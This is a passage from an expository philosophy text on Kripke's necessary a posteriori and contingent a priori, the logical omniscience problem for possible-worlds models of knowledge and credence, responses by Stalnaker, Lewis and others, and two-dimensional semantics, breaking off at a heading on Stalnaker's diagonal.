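Kripke extends his account of names to words for natural kinds, such as "gold", "tiger" and "water". People first identified water by its look and feel, and perhaps its taste, and chemists later discovered that it is H₂O. Kripke says that a liquid with the same look, feel and taste but a different chemical structure would have been "fool's water", just as iron pyrites is fool's gold. Even if this liquid had filled the rivers and lakes, it would not have been water. So water is H₂O in every possible world where there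 is any water, but reasoning alone could not have shown John Dalton, who thought that the formula was HO, that he was wrong. Hilary Putnam independently reached similar conclusions by imagining a lookalike liquid in a remote part of the actual universe.

Burgess points out that "Water is H₂O" differs from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" because "H₂O" is a formula that describes water's composition, not a second name for water. (A closer parallel to "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be "Gorse is furze", which has two names for one shrub.) The rigidity of "water" is therefore not enough to make the statement necessary. We also need the principle that a substance with a different composition would not have been the same substance. Burgess says that Kripke never states this principle explicitly but seems to rely on it in the example.

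The case of parentage needs a similar principle. Kripke asks whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of Mr and Mrs Truman. A newspaper could announce that she was without contradiction, and we would need evidence to refute it. Kripke then supposes that the story is false and her parents were who we think they were, and asks whether this very woman could have come from a different sperm and egg. He thinks that if the Trumans had had a daughter who looked just like her and even became Queen of England, that daughter would have been another woman. We can imagine Elizabeth's life taking a different course after her birth, he says, but it is harder to imagine her having different parents. He concedes that people who think about the example often remain unconvinced.

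The examples have different weak points. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessary if names are rigid, and there is a strong case that they are. The necessity of the claims about the lectern, water and the Queen depends on a further judgment about what it takes to be that very lectern, substance or person. But hardly anyone would deny that we need evidence to find out what a lectern is made of or who someone's parents are. Soames does deny that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses something we can know only from evidence.

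### The standard metre

Kripke also argues that some contingent truths are a priori. Suppose someone introduces the term "one metre" for the length that a certain stick in Paris, S, has at a certain time. She then seems to know, without measuring anything, that S is one metre long at that time. But if someone had heated S, it would have been longer than one metre at that time. "One metre" rigidly picks out a certain length, while "the length of S" picks out different lengths in different possible worlds. The definition fixes the reference of "one metre" but does not make the two expressions synonymous.

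Ludwig Wittgenstein held that we can say neither that the standard metre in Paris is one metre long nor that it isn't. Kripke thinks this must be wrong, and asks why the stick isn't one metre long if it is 39.37 inches long.

A more serious objection is that the definition does not give the speaker any a priori knowledge of a length. Stephen Yablo's *Soames on Kripke* describes the version in Soames's 2003 book. If the speaker can see the stick, she knows its length by looking, so her knowledge is a posteriori. If she cannot see it, she has no idea how long it is, and it would be strange if she could find out by introducing a word. If she could, a student asked in an examination who did a certain thing could pass by introducing "N" as a name for whoever did it and answering "N did".

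Yablo replies that "S is one metre long" can be known a priori even though "S is that long", said while looking at the stick, is always known from experience. When a speaker has just introduced "one metre", she understands "S is one metre long" partly by knowing that it ascribes to S its own length, which guarantees that the sentence is true. Yablo admits that this a priori knowledge is precarious, because as she gets used to thinking of a metre as *that* length, the guarantee may stop being part of how she understands the word, and her knowledge may no longer be a priori.

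So the case for the contingent a priori is weaker than the case for the necessary a posteriori, and Kripke seems to have thought so too. Burgess describes Kripke's claims about the contingent a priori as always guarded. In a late work, Kripke came close to accepting Harry Frankfurt's example of Descartes's "I think", which doesn't involve a measuring stick. Descartes could not doubt that he was thinking or that he existed, but both facts were contingent.

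### Why necessary truths seem contingent

Even people who follow the arguments about Hesperus and the lectern tend to feel that things could have turned out otherwise. Kripke imagines an opponent who uses this feeling to argue that the supposedly necessary truths are contingent. The opponent says that gold might have turned out to be a compound, that this table might have turned out to be made of ice, and that whatever could have turned out to be so could have been so.

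Kripke accepts that whatever could have turned out to be so could have been so. He denies that this table could have turned out to be made of ice. What could have happened, he says, is that somebody was in *qualitatively the same epistemic situation*, with just the same sensory evidence, but in front of a different table that was made of ice. We notice this real possibility and misdescribe it as a possibility for our own table. The other examples work in the same way:

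| What seems possible but is not | What really could have been the case |
|---|---|
| Hesperus is not Phosphorus. | Two different planets shine in those places in the evening and the morning. |
| This table is made of ice. | A table that looks and feels just like this one is made of ice. |
| Gold is a compound. | Some compound has all the properties by which people first identified gold. |

To get a contingent statement from an identity, one can replace each name with the description people used to fix its reference. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" then becomes "The body in that place in the evening is the body in that place in the morning", which is contingent because the descriptions are not rigid.

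Burgess thinks that the illusion comes partly from confusing what *we* can truly say about a situation with what people *in* it could truly say. People who had the same evidence as the ancient astronomers but were seeing two planets would speak truly if they said "Hesperus is not Phosphorus", because they would use the names for two different things. We would speak falsely if we used the same sentence to describe their situation, because we use both names for Venus. Understanding this may not make the illusion go away. Burgess cites David Papineau's comparison with optical illusions, which can persist after we have recognised them.

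Kripke says in a note that "Gold might turn out not to be an element" is correct, because "might" is epistemic and the evidence does not make us certain a priori that gold is an element. But "Gold might have turned out not to be an element" seems to be a metaphysical claim, and strictly speaking it is false.

In mathematics, by contrast, Kripke finds no lookalike of Fermat's last theorem that really could have been false. His explanation of apparent contingency therefore gives us a possible world to substitute for "this table is made of ice", but none for *r*.

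Burgess warns that philosophers should not declare a truth necessary and a posteriori whenever it suits them, because they also have to explain why it seems contingent. Kripke argues that materialists who identify pain with a brain state cannot explain this the way he does for other necessary a posteriori truths.

### Do we need evidence that Hesperus is Phosphorus?

Soames thinks that *Naming and Necessity* contains two routes to the necessary a posteriori and that only one works. That route relies on essential properties, as in the lectern argument. It applies when we know a priori that a property is essential to anything that has it, but need experience to know that a particular thing has it. It covers claims about the lectern, water and parentage, as well as non-identities such as "Greg Soames is not Brian Soames".

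Soames thinks Kripke's account of necessary truths that we need evidence to know does not cover "Hesperus is Phosphorus". His argument concerns the proposition that this sentence expresses, meaning what people believe or know when they believe or know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If names have no descriptive meaning, as Kripke holds, it is natural to think that the proposition is just that Venus is identical to Venus, which nobody needs evidence to know. One could reply that the proposition also includes the claim that Venus is visible in the evening and in the morning. We would then need evidence to know it, but it would no longer be necessary, because Venus might not have been visible in the morning.

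Soames therefore turns to another argument, which he finds in Kripke's explanation of apparent contingency. Kripke writes that we cannot know a priori that Hesperus is Phosphorus, because we could have had indistinguishable evidence and given the two names to different planets. Soames replies that this shows only that we need evidence to know that the *sentence* "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true. The proposition we actually express with it is true even in worlds where people with the same evidence use the sentence to say something false. To reach a conclusion about the proposition, Kripke would need a principle linking it to the sentence, roughly that anyone who understands a sentence is justified in believing what it expresses exactly when she is justified in accepting the sentence. He would also need a parallel principle for belief itself.

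Kripke's own example of Pierre shows what is wrong with such principles. In France, Pierre comes to accept "Londres est jolie" because of some picture postcards. He later moves to London, learns English and refuses to accept "London is pretty", without realising that this is the same city. The two sentences mean the same, so the principle for belief implies that Pierre both believes and does not believe that London is pretty. Soames then imagines a dialect of English that has borrowed the name "Londres". Pierre would need evidence to accept "Londres is London", but he could know the same proposition without evidence by accepting "London is London". Soames concludes that this proposition is knowable a priori, and that the proposition expressed by "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is too.

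Yablo, writing about the earlier version of this argument in Soames's 2003 book, replies that it relies on assumptions Kripke never made. The crucial one is that saying somebody knows a priori that Hesperus is Phosphorus reports her relation to a proposition. On that assumption, if "Hesperus is Hesperus" expresses the same proposition, no one can know one a priori and the other only a posteriori, yet Kripke thinks we do. In his preface, Kripke says he has no official doctrine about propositions in such cases and is unsure whether the notion still works there. He also suggests asking whether a particular person knows something a priori, instead of which truths anyone could know a priori. Yablo thinks Kripke could therefore allow that somebody might know a priori that Hesperus is Phosphorus, as long as our own knowledge of it is a posteriori.

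Yablo also offers his own test, by which a person knows something a priori if her understanding of the sentence guarantees that it is true. To understand "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", she must know what each name stands for, but she can know this without knowing that they stand for the same thing. Her understanding therefore does not guarantee that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true. Kripke wonders whether a parent who points at the morning star and tells a child "That is called 'Hesperus'" has taught the child the language wrongly. If so, the two names are not simply interchangeable for those who understand them, although they have the same reference.

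In *Kripke's sole route to the necessary a posteriori*, Eaker (2014) rejects Soames's reading altogether and argues that the faulty second argument is not in *Naming and Necessity*. Her claim also matters because Soames blames that argument for later two-dimensional accounts of the same examples. The text gives some support to both sides. Kripke says that we need evidence *because* people in the same epistemic situation could have named two planets, which sounds like an argument. But he is answering readers who feel that Hesperus might have turned out not to be Phosphorus, and Burgess says that Kripke regarded the a posteriori status of such identities as comparatively uncontroversial. If so, he had little reason to argue for it.

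Soames explains the astronomers' discovery by arguing that speakers often use a sentence to convey more than it strictly expresses. They may use "Hesperus is Phosphorus" to convey that the body visible in the evening is the body visible in the morning, which is a posteriori but contingent. On his view, then, the astronomers did not discover a necessary truth. This position is consistent, but it appeals mainly to people who already think that a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition. Soames accepts Kripke's other examples, so the disagreement does not cast doubt on the existence of necessary a posteriori truths.

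### Kneale's argument and what can be conceived

Martha Kneale argued before Kripke that some necessary truths are a posteriori. Leech (2019), in *Martha Kneale on Why Metaphysical Necessities Are Not A Priori*, finds the idea in a paper that Kneale gave to the Aristotelian Society in June 1938. Kneale was interested in truths whose denials are inconceivable but not self-contradictory. One of her examples is that if "There was a battle" is ever true, it remains true forever. Others concern relations between colours, such as that red is more like pink than like yellow.

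Isaiah Berlin had discussed the colour examples the year before and concluded that they are a priori, because their denials are meaningless and so leave nothing for experience to rule out. Kneale answered that we must know what a denial means before we can know that it is necessarily false. She argued that we cannot define the terms in these truths through one another, since the truths would then be analytic, so we have to learn the terms by experiencing the things they apply to. But the truths do not imply that any such things exist. In a universe without colour, it would still be true that red is more like pink than like yellow, but nobody could know it.

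One might object that people need experience only to acquire the concept of red, and that what they then work out with it can still be a priori, as philosophers commonly say about "All green things are coloured". Leech replies that in Kneale's cases, the same experience of seeing red, pink and yellow gives us the concepts and shows us how the colours are related. She allows that this differs from ordinary a posteriori knowledge, and that Kneale may have found cases that are neither clearly a priori nor clearly a posteriori.

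Kneale's examples separate necessity from a priori knowledge, but none of them involves something that we can conceive of but that could not have been so. For instance, nobody can conceive of red being more like yellow than like pink. Kripke's examples do seem to involve such things. He says we can imagine discovering that the wooden-looking table is made of ice, although once we know it is wood, we cannot imagine circumstances in which that table would have been made of ice. Soames takes this to show that we can coherently conceive of things being some ways they could not have been, and that we need evidence to rule those ways out.

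A model of what Kripke knew before he examined the lectern therefore needs a point for the case where it is made of ice. The example is compatible with two accounts of that point. It could be a possible world where a different lectern, made of ice, stands in the same place, as Kripke's explanation of apparent contingency suggests. Or it could represent this very lectern as made of ice, in which case it is not a possible world.

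## What goes wrong when metaphysically possible worlds model knowledge

The objection from missing worlds is that every necessary truth raises the same difficulty as Kripke's lectern. If all the points in a model of knowledge are possible worlds, nobody can fail to know a necessary truth.

### Everyone knows every necessary truth

The derivation needs two assumptions. The first is that a person knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true at every point compatible with what she knows, a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. The second is that all these points are possible worlds. Now let *p* be any necessary truth.

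1. *p* is true at every possible world, because it is necessary.
2. Every point compatible with what she knows is a possible world.
3. So *p* is true at every point compatible with what she knows.
4. So, by the definition, she knows that *p*.

The argument does not depend on who she is or what evidence she has. If it is sound, everyone alive in 1859 knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and nobody could truly say "The Riemann hypothesis may be false", because the hypothesis is false in no possible world. The model of Ana's knowledge included the point *r* so that such a statement could be true, and the second assumption removes that point.

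"Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true at every possible world where Venus exists, but Venus does not exist at every possible world. An ancient astronomer has often seen Venus in the evening and in the morning, and thinks she has seen two bodies. She knows that Hesperus exists, so Venus exists at every world compatible with what she knows. By the definition, she therefore already knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

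The model also fails to represent some discoveries. If learning means ruling out metaphysically possible worlds, people can learn something only if there is such a world to rule out. But Whittle (2009) observes in *Epistemically Possible Worlds and Propositions* that when people learned that water is H₂O, they eliminated an epistemic possibility but no metaphysical one.

Soames could accept the result about the astronomer, since he thinks nobody needs evidence to know the proposition that Hesperus is Phosphorus. But he thinks we do need evidence to know what the lectern is made of, and the same derivation implies that people who have never been near the lecture room know that the lectern is not made of ice.

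### Only one necessary proposition

Many philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds at which it is true. Sets with the same members are the same set, so there is only one necessary proposition, the set of all possible worlds. Whittle points out that the proposition that water is H₂O is then the same as the proposition that tigers are animals. On the usual view of mathematics, it is also the same as the Riemann hypothesis and the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4.

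This result does not depend on Hintikka's definition. If knowledge is a relation between a person and a proposition, and there is only one necessary proposition, then a child who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 thereby knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal treats this as a weaker version of the problem, which remains for those who reject the definition.

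If propositions are sets of metaphysically possible worlds, there is only one impossible proposition, the empty set. Schoonen (2016), in *Thinking the Impossible*, gives the example of Mary, who believes that Fermat's last theorem is false but does not believe that 2 + 2 ≠ 4. Both beliefs would have the empty set as their object, so she could not have one without the other. The problem is worse on Hintikka's approach, where Mary believes whatever is true at every possible world compatible with her beliefs. If she believes something impossible, there are no such worlds, so every claim is trivially true at all of them and Mary believes everything.

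One reason to accept such coarse propositions is that finer ones lead to a paradox. Suppose that propositions have parts, as sentences do, so that the proposition that *a* is *F* is made up of the thing *a* and the property *F*. Whittle defines a property *R* that applies to the proposition that *a* is *F* exactly when that proposition is not itself *F*. Now take the proposition that *b* is *R*. It is *R* exactly when it is not *R*, which is a contradiction. The common remedy is to sort propositions into levels and allow each property to apply only to things at lower levels. But then nobody can say of all propositions at once that whoever knows one knows something true. Sets of possible worlds avoid the paradox because there is no single way to divide a set of worlds into a thing and a property. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish a proposition about water from one about tigers when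 both are true in exactly the same worlds.

### Certainty about every theorem

Degrees of belief lead to a similar result. A person's *credence* in a claim is her confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose she divides a total credence of 1 among the possible worlds, and her credence in *p* is the sum of the credences she gives to the worlds where *p* is true. If *p* is necessary, it is true in every world, so her credence in it is 1. For example, before Ana looks in the box, she might give credence 1/2 to *h* and 1/2 to *t*. The Riemann hypothesis is true at both points, so her credence in it is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. She can doubt it only by giving some credence to *r*.

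Alpöge's proof could not have raised anybody's confidence in the hypothesis if everyone already had credence 1 in it. Similarly, if *p* entails *q*, then *q* is true at every world where *p* is, so on this model nobody can be more confident of *p* than of *q*. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, apply this to the Peano axioms of arithmetic and Fermat's last theorem. If the theorem follows from the axioms, anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of the theorem. But for a time in the 1990s, Andrew Wiles, who eventually proved the theorem, was certain of the axioms and not of the theorem.

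A person with credence 1 in a claim should be willing to bet anything on it for the smallest gain. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, Bjerring (2010) says he would refuse to bet his laptop and everything stored on it against a penny that Fermat's last theorem is true, although Wiles had proved it years before. He says he would accept the same bet that his bike is not red and blue all over.

In a 1967 paper on personal probability, Ian Hacking addressed this problem by proposing that a person's credences need to respect a logical fact only when she knows that it is one. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, cite him for the idea that everyday standards of rationality do not require logical omniscience. On Hacking's proposal, a mathematician who doubts an unproved theorem need not be irrational. But if she has credence 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis, she must assign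 the other 0.1 to points where it is false, and if the hypothesis is true, no possible world is such a point.

### The astronomer and the mathematician

Suppose that in October 2026 a mathematician fully understands the Riemann hypothesis but is unsure whether it is true. Like the astronomer, she is ignorant of a necessary truth. She needs only to reason further from axioms she already accepts, whereas the astronomer cannot learn the truth without making observations.

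A perfect reasoner would immediately draw every conclusion that follows from what she knows. If she knew the axioms behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, she would have known in October 2026 that the hypothesis is true. She would still not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus unless somebody had studied the sky. Some defenders of the formalism say that it describes ideal reasoners. This may justify treating the mathematician as knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it cannot justify treating the astronomer as knowing that Hesperus is Phosphorus before anyone has made the observations.

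Conversely, a model can allow for the astronomer's ignorance but not the mathematician's. Suppose we add points at which Hesperus and Phosphorus are two planets, but still require logic to hold at every point. Any premises the mathematician knows are true at every point compatible with what she knows. If *q* follows from those premises, *q* is also true at all of these points, so the model implies that she knows *q*. In particular, if she knows axioms that entail the Riemann hypothesis, the model implies that she knows the hypothesis is true.

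Somebody is *logically omniscient* if she knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what she knows. (Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, uses "logical omniscience" for knowing every necessary truth, and "the problem of deduction" for knowing every consequence of what one knows or believes.) Hintikka proposed two ways of avoiding logical omniscience, but Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that neither works. One could also try to avoid it by adding impossible worlds where logic fails.

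### Ignorance about sentences

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis defend modeling knowledge with possible worlds alone. They accept that there is only one necessary proposition and that everybody knows it, and they try to explain why people seem not to.

They accept this because of a view about what beliefs are. For Stalnaker, to believe that *p* is partly to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true. It is also to be in a state that, under normal conditions, one is in only if *p* is true. If *p* entails *q*, a state that occurs only when *p* is true also occurs only when *q* is true. Similarly, a thermometer that reads 30 degrees only when the temperature is 30 also gives that reading only when the temperature is above 20. On this view, logical omniscience follows from what belief is, not from an artificial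 formalism.

The first part of their defence is that apparent ignorance of a necessary truth is really ignorance about words. Schwarz illustrates the general idea with temperature in the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*. A man in a T-shirt may say that he does not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he does not know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" picks out. Stalnaker argues that, similarly, people who seem not to know a necessary truth fail to know that a certain sentence expresses the necessary proposition. The sentence could have had another meaning, so what it expresses is contingent, and possible worlds can represent ignorance of it.

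This works well for the astronomer. Until she makes the right observations, she cannot rule out the worlds Kripke described, where people give the two names to two planets and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses a falsehood. Those worlds are outside Stalnaker's *diagonal proposition* for the sentence, which is the set of worlds at which the sentence, as people use it there, is true. When she rules them out, she learns about more than words, since they contain a second planet. She also doesn't need names for what she sees. Onofri notes that Stalnaker thought the usual label "metalinguistic" misleading, because the strategy also covers non-linguistic representations.

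The drawback of this defence is that, as on Soames's view, what the astronomer discovers is contingent, and she knew the necessary truth all along. But the defence uses only possible worlds and gives a believable account of what her observations rule out.

The mathematician's uncertainty is harder to model. The zeros of the zeta function could not have been elsewhere, so if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the sentence "The Riemann hypothesis is true" expresses a falsehood only in worlds where its words mean something else. But she knows what the words mean, and her case has no equivalent of the second planet for her to be unsure about.

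Soysal mentions a reply in the spirit of Carnap. Suppose mathematical truths are analytic, and mathematicians try to find out whether sentences follow from axioms. A mathematician can then understand every word of a sentence and still not know whether it expresses a necessary truth, because she does not know whether it follows from the axioms. Soysal sympathises with this view of mathematics but does not rely on it to defend Stalnaker.

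Other critics doubt that sentences are the right objects for such beliefs. Bjerring and Tang report an example from Hartry Field. One person believes that a 60-degree angle can be divided into three equal parts with the usual geometrical tools, and another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither belief can be true, but the first leads to work with a compass and the second to work with coloured pencils. Field doubts that different attitudes to sentences can explain this difference in behaviour. This is awkward for Stalnaker because, on his theory, we attribute beliefs to explain behaviour.

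Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, raises a variant of the logician Alonzo Church's objection from translation. The general worry is that if an English speaker's doubt is about an English sentence, a French speaker's doubt must be about a French one, although both seem unsure about the same thing. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a University of Tartu thesis, answers that the same sentence can be written in two languages. This requires a standard for when two sentences are the same. Expressing the same set of worlds is too weak a standard, because all true mathematical sentences would then be one sentence. The reply therefore seems to need a finer notion of meaning than sets of possible worlds provide.

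### Knowing the axioms

Even if the mathematician's ignorance is about sentences, logical omniscience returns. Stalnaker raises this problem himself, and credits Lawrence Powers, Kripke and Field with versions of it. Suppose that the mathematician knows that the axioms, as sentences, express truths. She also knows that the rules of proof lead from sentences that express truths only to others that do. Three things then hold at every world compatible with what she knows:

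1. The axioms express truths.
2. If the axioms express truths, so does any sentence that the rules allow us to derive from them.
3. The rules allow us to derive the sentence that states the Riemann hypothesis.

The first two hold because she knows them. The third holds because it is a necessary truth that applying certain rules to certain strings of symbols yields a certain other string. So the sentence expresses a truth at every world compatible with what she knows. She therefore knows that it expresses a truth, which contradicts the assumption that she doesn't.

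The second part of Stalnaker and Lewis's defence is *fragmentation*, on which one person can have several separate bodies of belief. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Different beliefs guided him in different situations, and he had not put them together. Elga and Rayo compare two people trying to complete a word that ends in "mt". Both can spell "dreamt", but only one can use that knowledge to complete the word. Elga and Rayo represent such a person by several assignments of credence, one for each kind of choice she may face. A mathematician could know one axiom in one body of belief and a second axiom in another. She would not know what follows from the two together until she combined them.

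Fragmentation is plausible for Lewis and for the crossword, but less so for the mathematician. Soysal imagines someone who writes down all the axioms and rules as she starts looking for a proof. She has a single task and everything relevant to it in front of her, but she still does not know the theorem. It would be odd to say that she has stopped knowing one of the axioms.

Bjerring and Tang argue that even a small fragment contains too much knowledge. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so within it a person knows all the consequences of whatever she knows. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to generate theorems far too complicated for any ordinary person to recognise.

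A defender could make the fragments so small that they never contain two premises and the relevant rule. But then someone could know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and nothing would guarantee that she could conclude that Rome has many fountains. Most people can draw such conclusions, and Elga and Rayo want their theory to allow for this. This is difficult because a long proof consists of obvious steps, and if a person's credences in some situation respect every step, they also respect the whole proof.

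Alternatively, a defender could say that a person may know a rule in general without recognising a particular instance of it. This happens, especially to beginners in logic. Bjerring and Tang reply that people usually miss an instance because they have not grasped the form of the sentences, whereas the person in their example understands each premise. They ask the defender to explain what else that person could be missing.

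### Having information and being able to use it

Schwarz thinks the difficult cases involve information that people have but cannot use. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is always divisible by 3, the number is divisible by 3 exactly when *a* + *b* is. She could not have said "I didn't know that" at any step, even about what the words meant. He also gives the example of a poor chess player who knows where every piece can go but overlooks a checkmate in two moves. Schwarz argues that fragmentation is too crude for such cases because people can often combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight.

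Soysal proposes adding a condition to the definition of knowledge. To know that a sentence expresses the necessary proposition, a person must have information that rules out the worlds where it does not. She must also have an algorithm that reliably answers "True" when she tries to determine whether the sentence is true, within some limit on time, attention and other resources. She may calculate the answer or retrieve it from a reliable memory. Someone who would need months to check whether 38,629 is prime does not know that it is. The mathematician can therefore know the axioms without knowing the Riemann hypothesis, and we need not divide her mind into fragments.

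Onofri reaches a similar view by reinterpreting one of Stalnaker's own examples. A machine receives two whole numbers. One component computes whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together their states determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine cannot act on this until an engineer adds a third component that compares them. Onofri thinks the limitation comes from how the machine processes its representations and need not involve separate bodies of belief. He then describes a machine that can detect that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third, but not that the first entails the third. He presents this as a framework for a solution, not yet a complete one.

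These proposals describe the mathematician more believably, but they abandon half of the original definition. Truth at every world compatible with a person's information is still necessary for knowledge but no longer sufficient. Possible worlds represent the information she has, and facts about computation or processing explain why she cannot use all of it.

Metaphysically possible worlds do not yet explain why a speaker could truly say in October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis may be false. On the standard clause for "possibly", her remark is true only if the hypothesis is false at some world compatible with her information. If the hypothesis is in fact true, there is no such world. Worlds where the sentence expresses a different, false claim do not help, because her information about the axioms and rules excludes them too. A defender could say instead that "*p* may be false" means only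 that she does not know that *p*. This makes her remark true, but it gives up the idea that a claim is epistemically possible when it is true at some point in a range.

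## One set of worlds with two ways of evaluating a sentence

Kripke described possible worlds where two different planets shine in the places of Hesperus and Phosphorus, but he denied that Hesperus is distinct from Phosphorus in any of them. *Two-dimensional semantics* starts from the idea that we can ask two questions about such a world. We consider the world *as actual* when we ask what is true if we live in it, and the answer is that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. We consider it *as counterfactual* when we ask what would have been true if it had come about instead of ours. Hesperus would then still have been Phosphorus, because both names stand for Venus.

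The two questions match the two kinds of conditional about Kennedy's murder. We consider a world as actual when we evaluate "If the oceans are full of some other chemical, then water is that chemical", which seems true. We consider the same world as counterfactual when we evaluate "If the oceans had been full of some other chemical, then water would have been that chemical", which is false on Kripke's view. Defenders of two-dimensional semantics hope to represent both what might be and what might have been with a single set of possible worlds.

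### Water in two worlds

Let "the watery stuff" mean the clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes. In our world it is H₂O, and in another possible world it is a different chemical, which Putnam called XYZ. Suppose that "water" rigidly picks out whatever the watery stuff is in the world we consider as actual. This rule is too simple, but it shows how the method works.

Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, uses these two worlds to draw up a table for the word "water", and we can do the same for whole sentences. Each row supposes that a certain world is actual, which settles what "water" stands for. Each column is a world at which we then check whether the sentence is true. Here is the table for "Water is H₂O":

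| | At the H₂O world | At the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| If the H₂O world is actual | True | True |
| If the XYZ world is actual | False | False |

In the top row "water" stands for H₂O, and H₂O is H₂O at both worlds. In the bottom row "water" stands for XYZ, which is not H₂O at either world. We live in the H₂O world, so the top row shows whether the sentence is true at each world considered as counterfactual. It is true in every cell of that row, so it is necessary, as Kripke said. The *diagonal*, from top left to bottom right, contains the cells where the row and column have the same world. It shows whether the sentence is true at each world considered as actual. The sentence is false in one of those cells, which fits the fact that nobody could find out by reasoning alone that water is H₂O.

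The table for "Water is the watery stuff" has the opposite pattern:

| | At the H₂O world | At the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| If the H₂O world is actual | True | False |
| If the XYZ world is actual | False | True |

"The watery stuff" picks out H₂O at the H₂O world and XYZ at the XYZ world, whichever row we are in, so it is not rigid. In the top row "water" stands for H₂O, which is not the watery stuff at the XYZ world, so the sentence is contingent. But the sentence is true in both cells on the diagonal. Whichever of the two worlds we live in, water is the watery stuff there, and someone who knows the rule for "water" can work this out without knowing any chemistry.

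Chalmers generalises from such cases. A sentence is metaphysically necessary if and only if it is true at every world considered as counterfactual, and a priori if and only if it is true at every world considered as actual. An intension is a function from worlds to truth values. Chalmers calls the row for our own world the sentence's *secondary intension* and the diagonal its *primary intension*. A necessary a posteriori truth has a secondary intension that is true everywhere and a primary intension that is false somewhere. For a contingent a priori truth, it is the other way round.

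### The chemist and the mathematician

Suppose a chemist has not finished her experiments on water and cannot rule out the XYZ world. "Water may not be H₂O" is true when she says it, because "Water is not H₂O" is true at the XYZ world considered as actual. "Water could have failed to be H₂O" concerns the same two worlds but is false, because "Water is not H₂O" is false throughout the top row.

This also answers Whittle's point that people who learned that water is H₂O eliminated no metaphysical possibility. They eliminated the XYZ world, which is metaphysically possible, although water is H₂O there when we consider it as counterfactual. The same approach works for degrees of belief. If the chemist gives credence 0.7 to the H₂O world and 0.3 to the XYZ world, her credence in "Water is H₂O" is the total credence she gives to worlds where the diagonal is true, which is 0.7. Using the worlds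 where the top row is true would give 1.

Two-dimensional semantics does not help with the mathematician who doubted the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026. If the hypothesis is a priori, it is true in every cell of its table, and her credence in it is still 1. Chalmers accepts that all logical and mathematical truths have the same primary intension. To distinguish their meanings, he suggests *structured* intensions, which are built from the intensions of a sentence's parts. "2 + 2 = 4" and the Riemann hypothesis have different parts, so they have different structured intensions. But this still leaves the mathematician no world to rule out. Two-dimensional semantics therefore answers the objection from missing worlds at most for Kripke's examples.

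### Contexts and the word "actually"

Philosophers first used tables of this kind for a few special words. David Kaplan studied *indexicals*, such as "I", "here" and "now", which stand for different things in different contexts. In his theory, the rows are contexts of use, each with a speaker and a time, and the columns are worlds where what the speaker said is evaluated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) gives the example of Barack Obama saying "I am here" at his inauguration. What he said is contingent, because it is false at a world where Hillary Clinton won the election and he is at home in Chicago. But the rules for "I" and "here" ensure that anyone who says "I am here" speaks truly, so every entry on the diagonal is "true".

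Kaplan's tables do not do the same for names, because he held that a name stands for the same thing in every context. "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" is therefore true in every cell, although people need evidence to know it.

Gareth Evans (1979) studied names that a speaker introduces with a description, such as "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. Evans called the sentence "If anyone invented the zip, Julius did" *superficially contingent*, because somebody else might have invented the zip. But it is *deeply necessary*, because the rule for "Julius" guarantees that it is true.

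Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone (1980) made these two notions of necessity precise with a logic for the word "actually". The word has work to do in sentences like "It is possible for everything that is actually red to be shiny". This requires a single world where all the things that are red in *our* world are shiny, so we have to keep track of our own world while evaluating the sentence at another. In a slightly simplified form, sentences are true or false at a pair of worlds (*v*, *w*), where *v* is the world considered as actual and *w* is the world of evaluation:

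- "Necessarily *p*" is true at (*v*, *w*) if and only if *p* is true at (*v*, *u*) for every world *u*.
- "Actually *p*" is true at (*v*, *w*) if and only if *p* is true at (*v*, *v*).
- "Fixedly *p*" is true at (*v*, *w*) if and only if *p* is true at (*u*, *w*) for every world *u*.

"Necessarily *p*" therefore requires *p* to be true at every pair in the same row. "Fixedly actually *p*" requires *p* to be true at every pair on the diagonal, that is, at (*u*, *u*) for every *u*.

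The coin in the box landed heads, so *h* is the actual world. "The coin actually landed heads" is true at both (*h*, *h*) and (*h*, *t*), so it is necessary, even though the coin could have landed tails. It is not *fixedly* actually true, because it is false at (*t*, *t*), and nobody can know it without looking in the box. "The coin landed heads if and only if it actually landed heads" is true at (*h*, *h*) and (*t*, *t*) but false at (*h*, *t*), so it is contingent, yet anyone can know it without looking.

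Davies and Humberstone suggested that "Julius" is short for "the actual inventor of the zip" and, more tentatively, that "water" is short for something like "the actual watery stuff". They did not think ordinary names contain a hidden "actually", so on their account a true identity between two ordinary names is true at every point on the diagonal, and the tables do not explain why we need evidence to know it.

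### Stalnaker's diagonal

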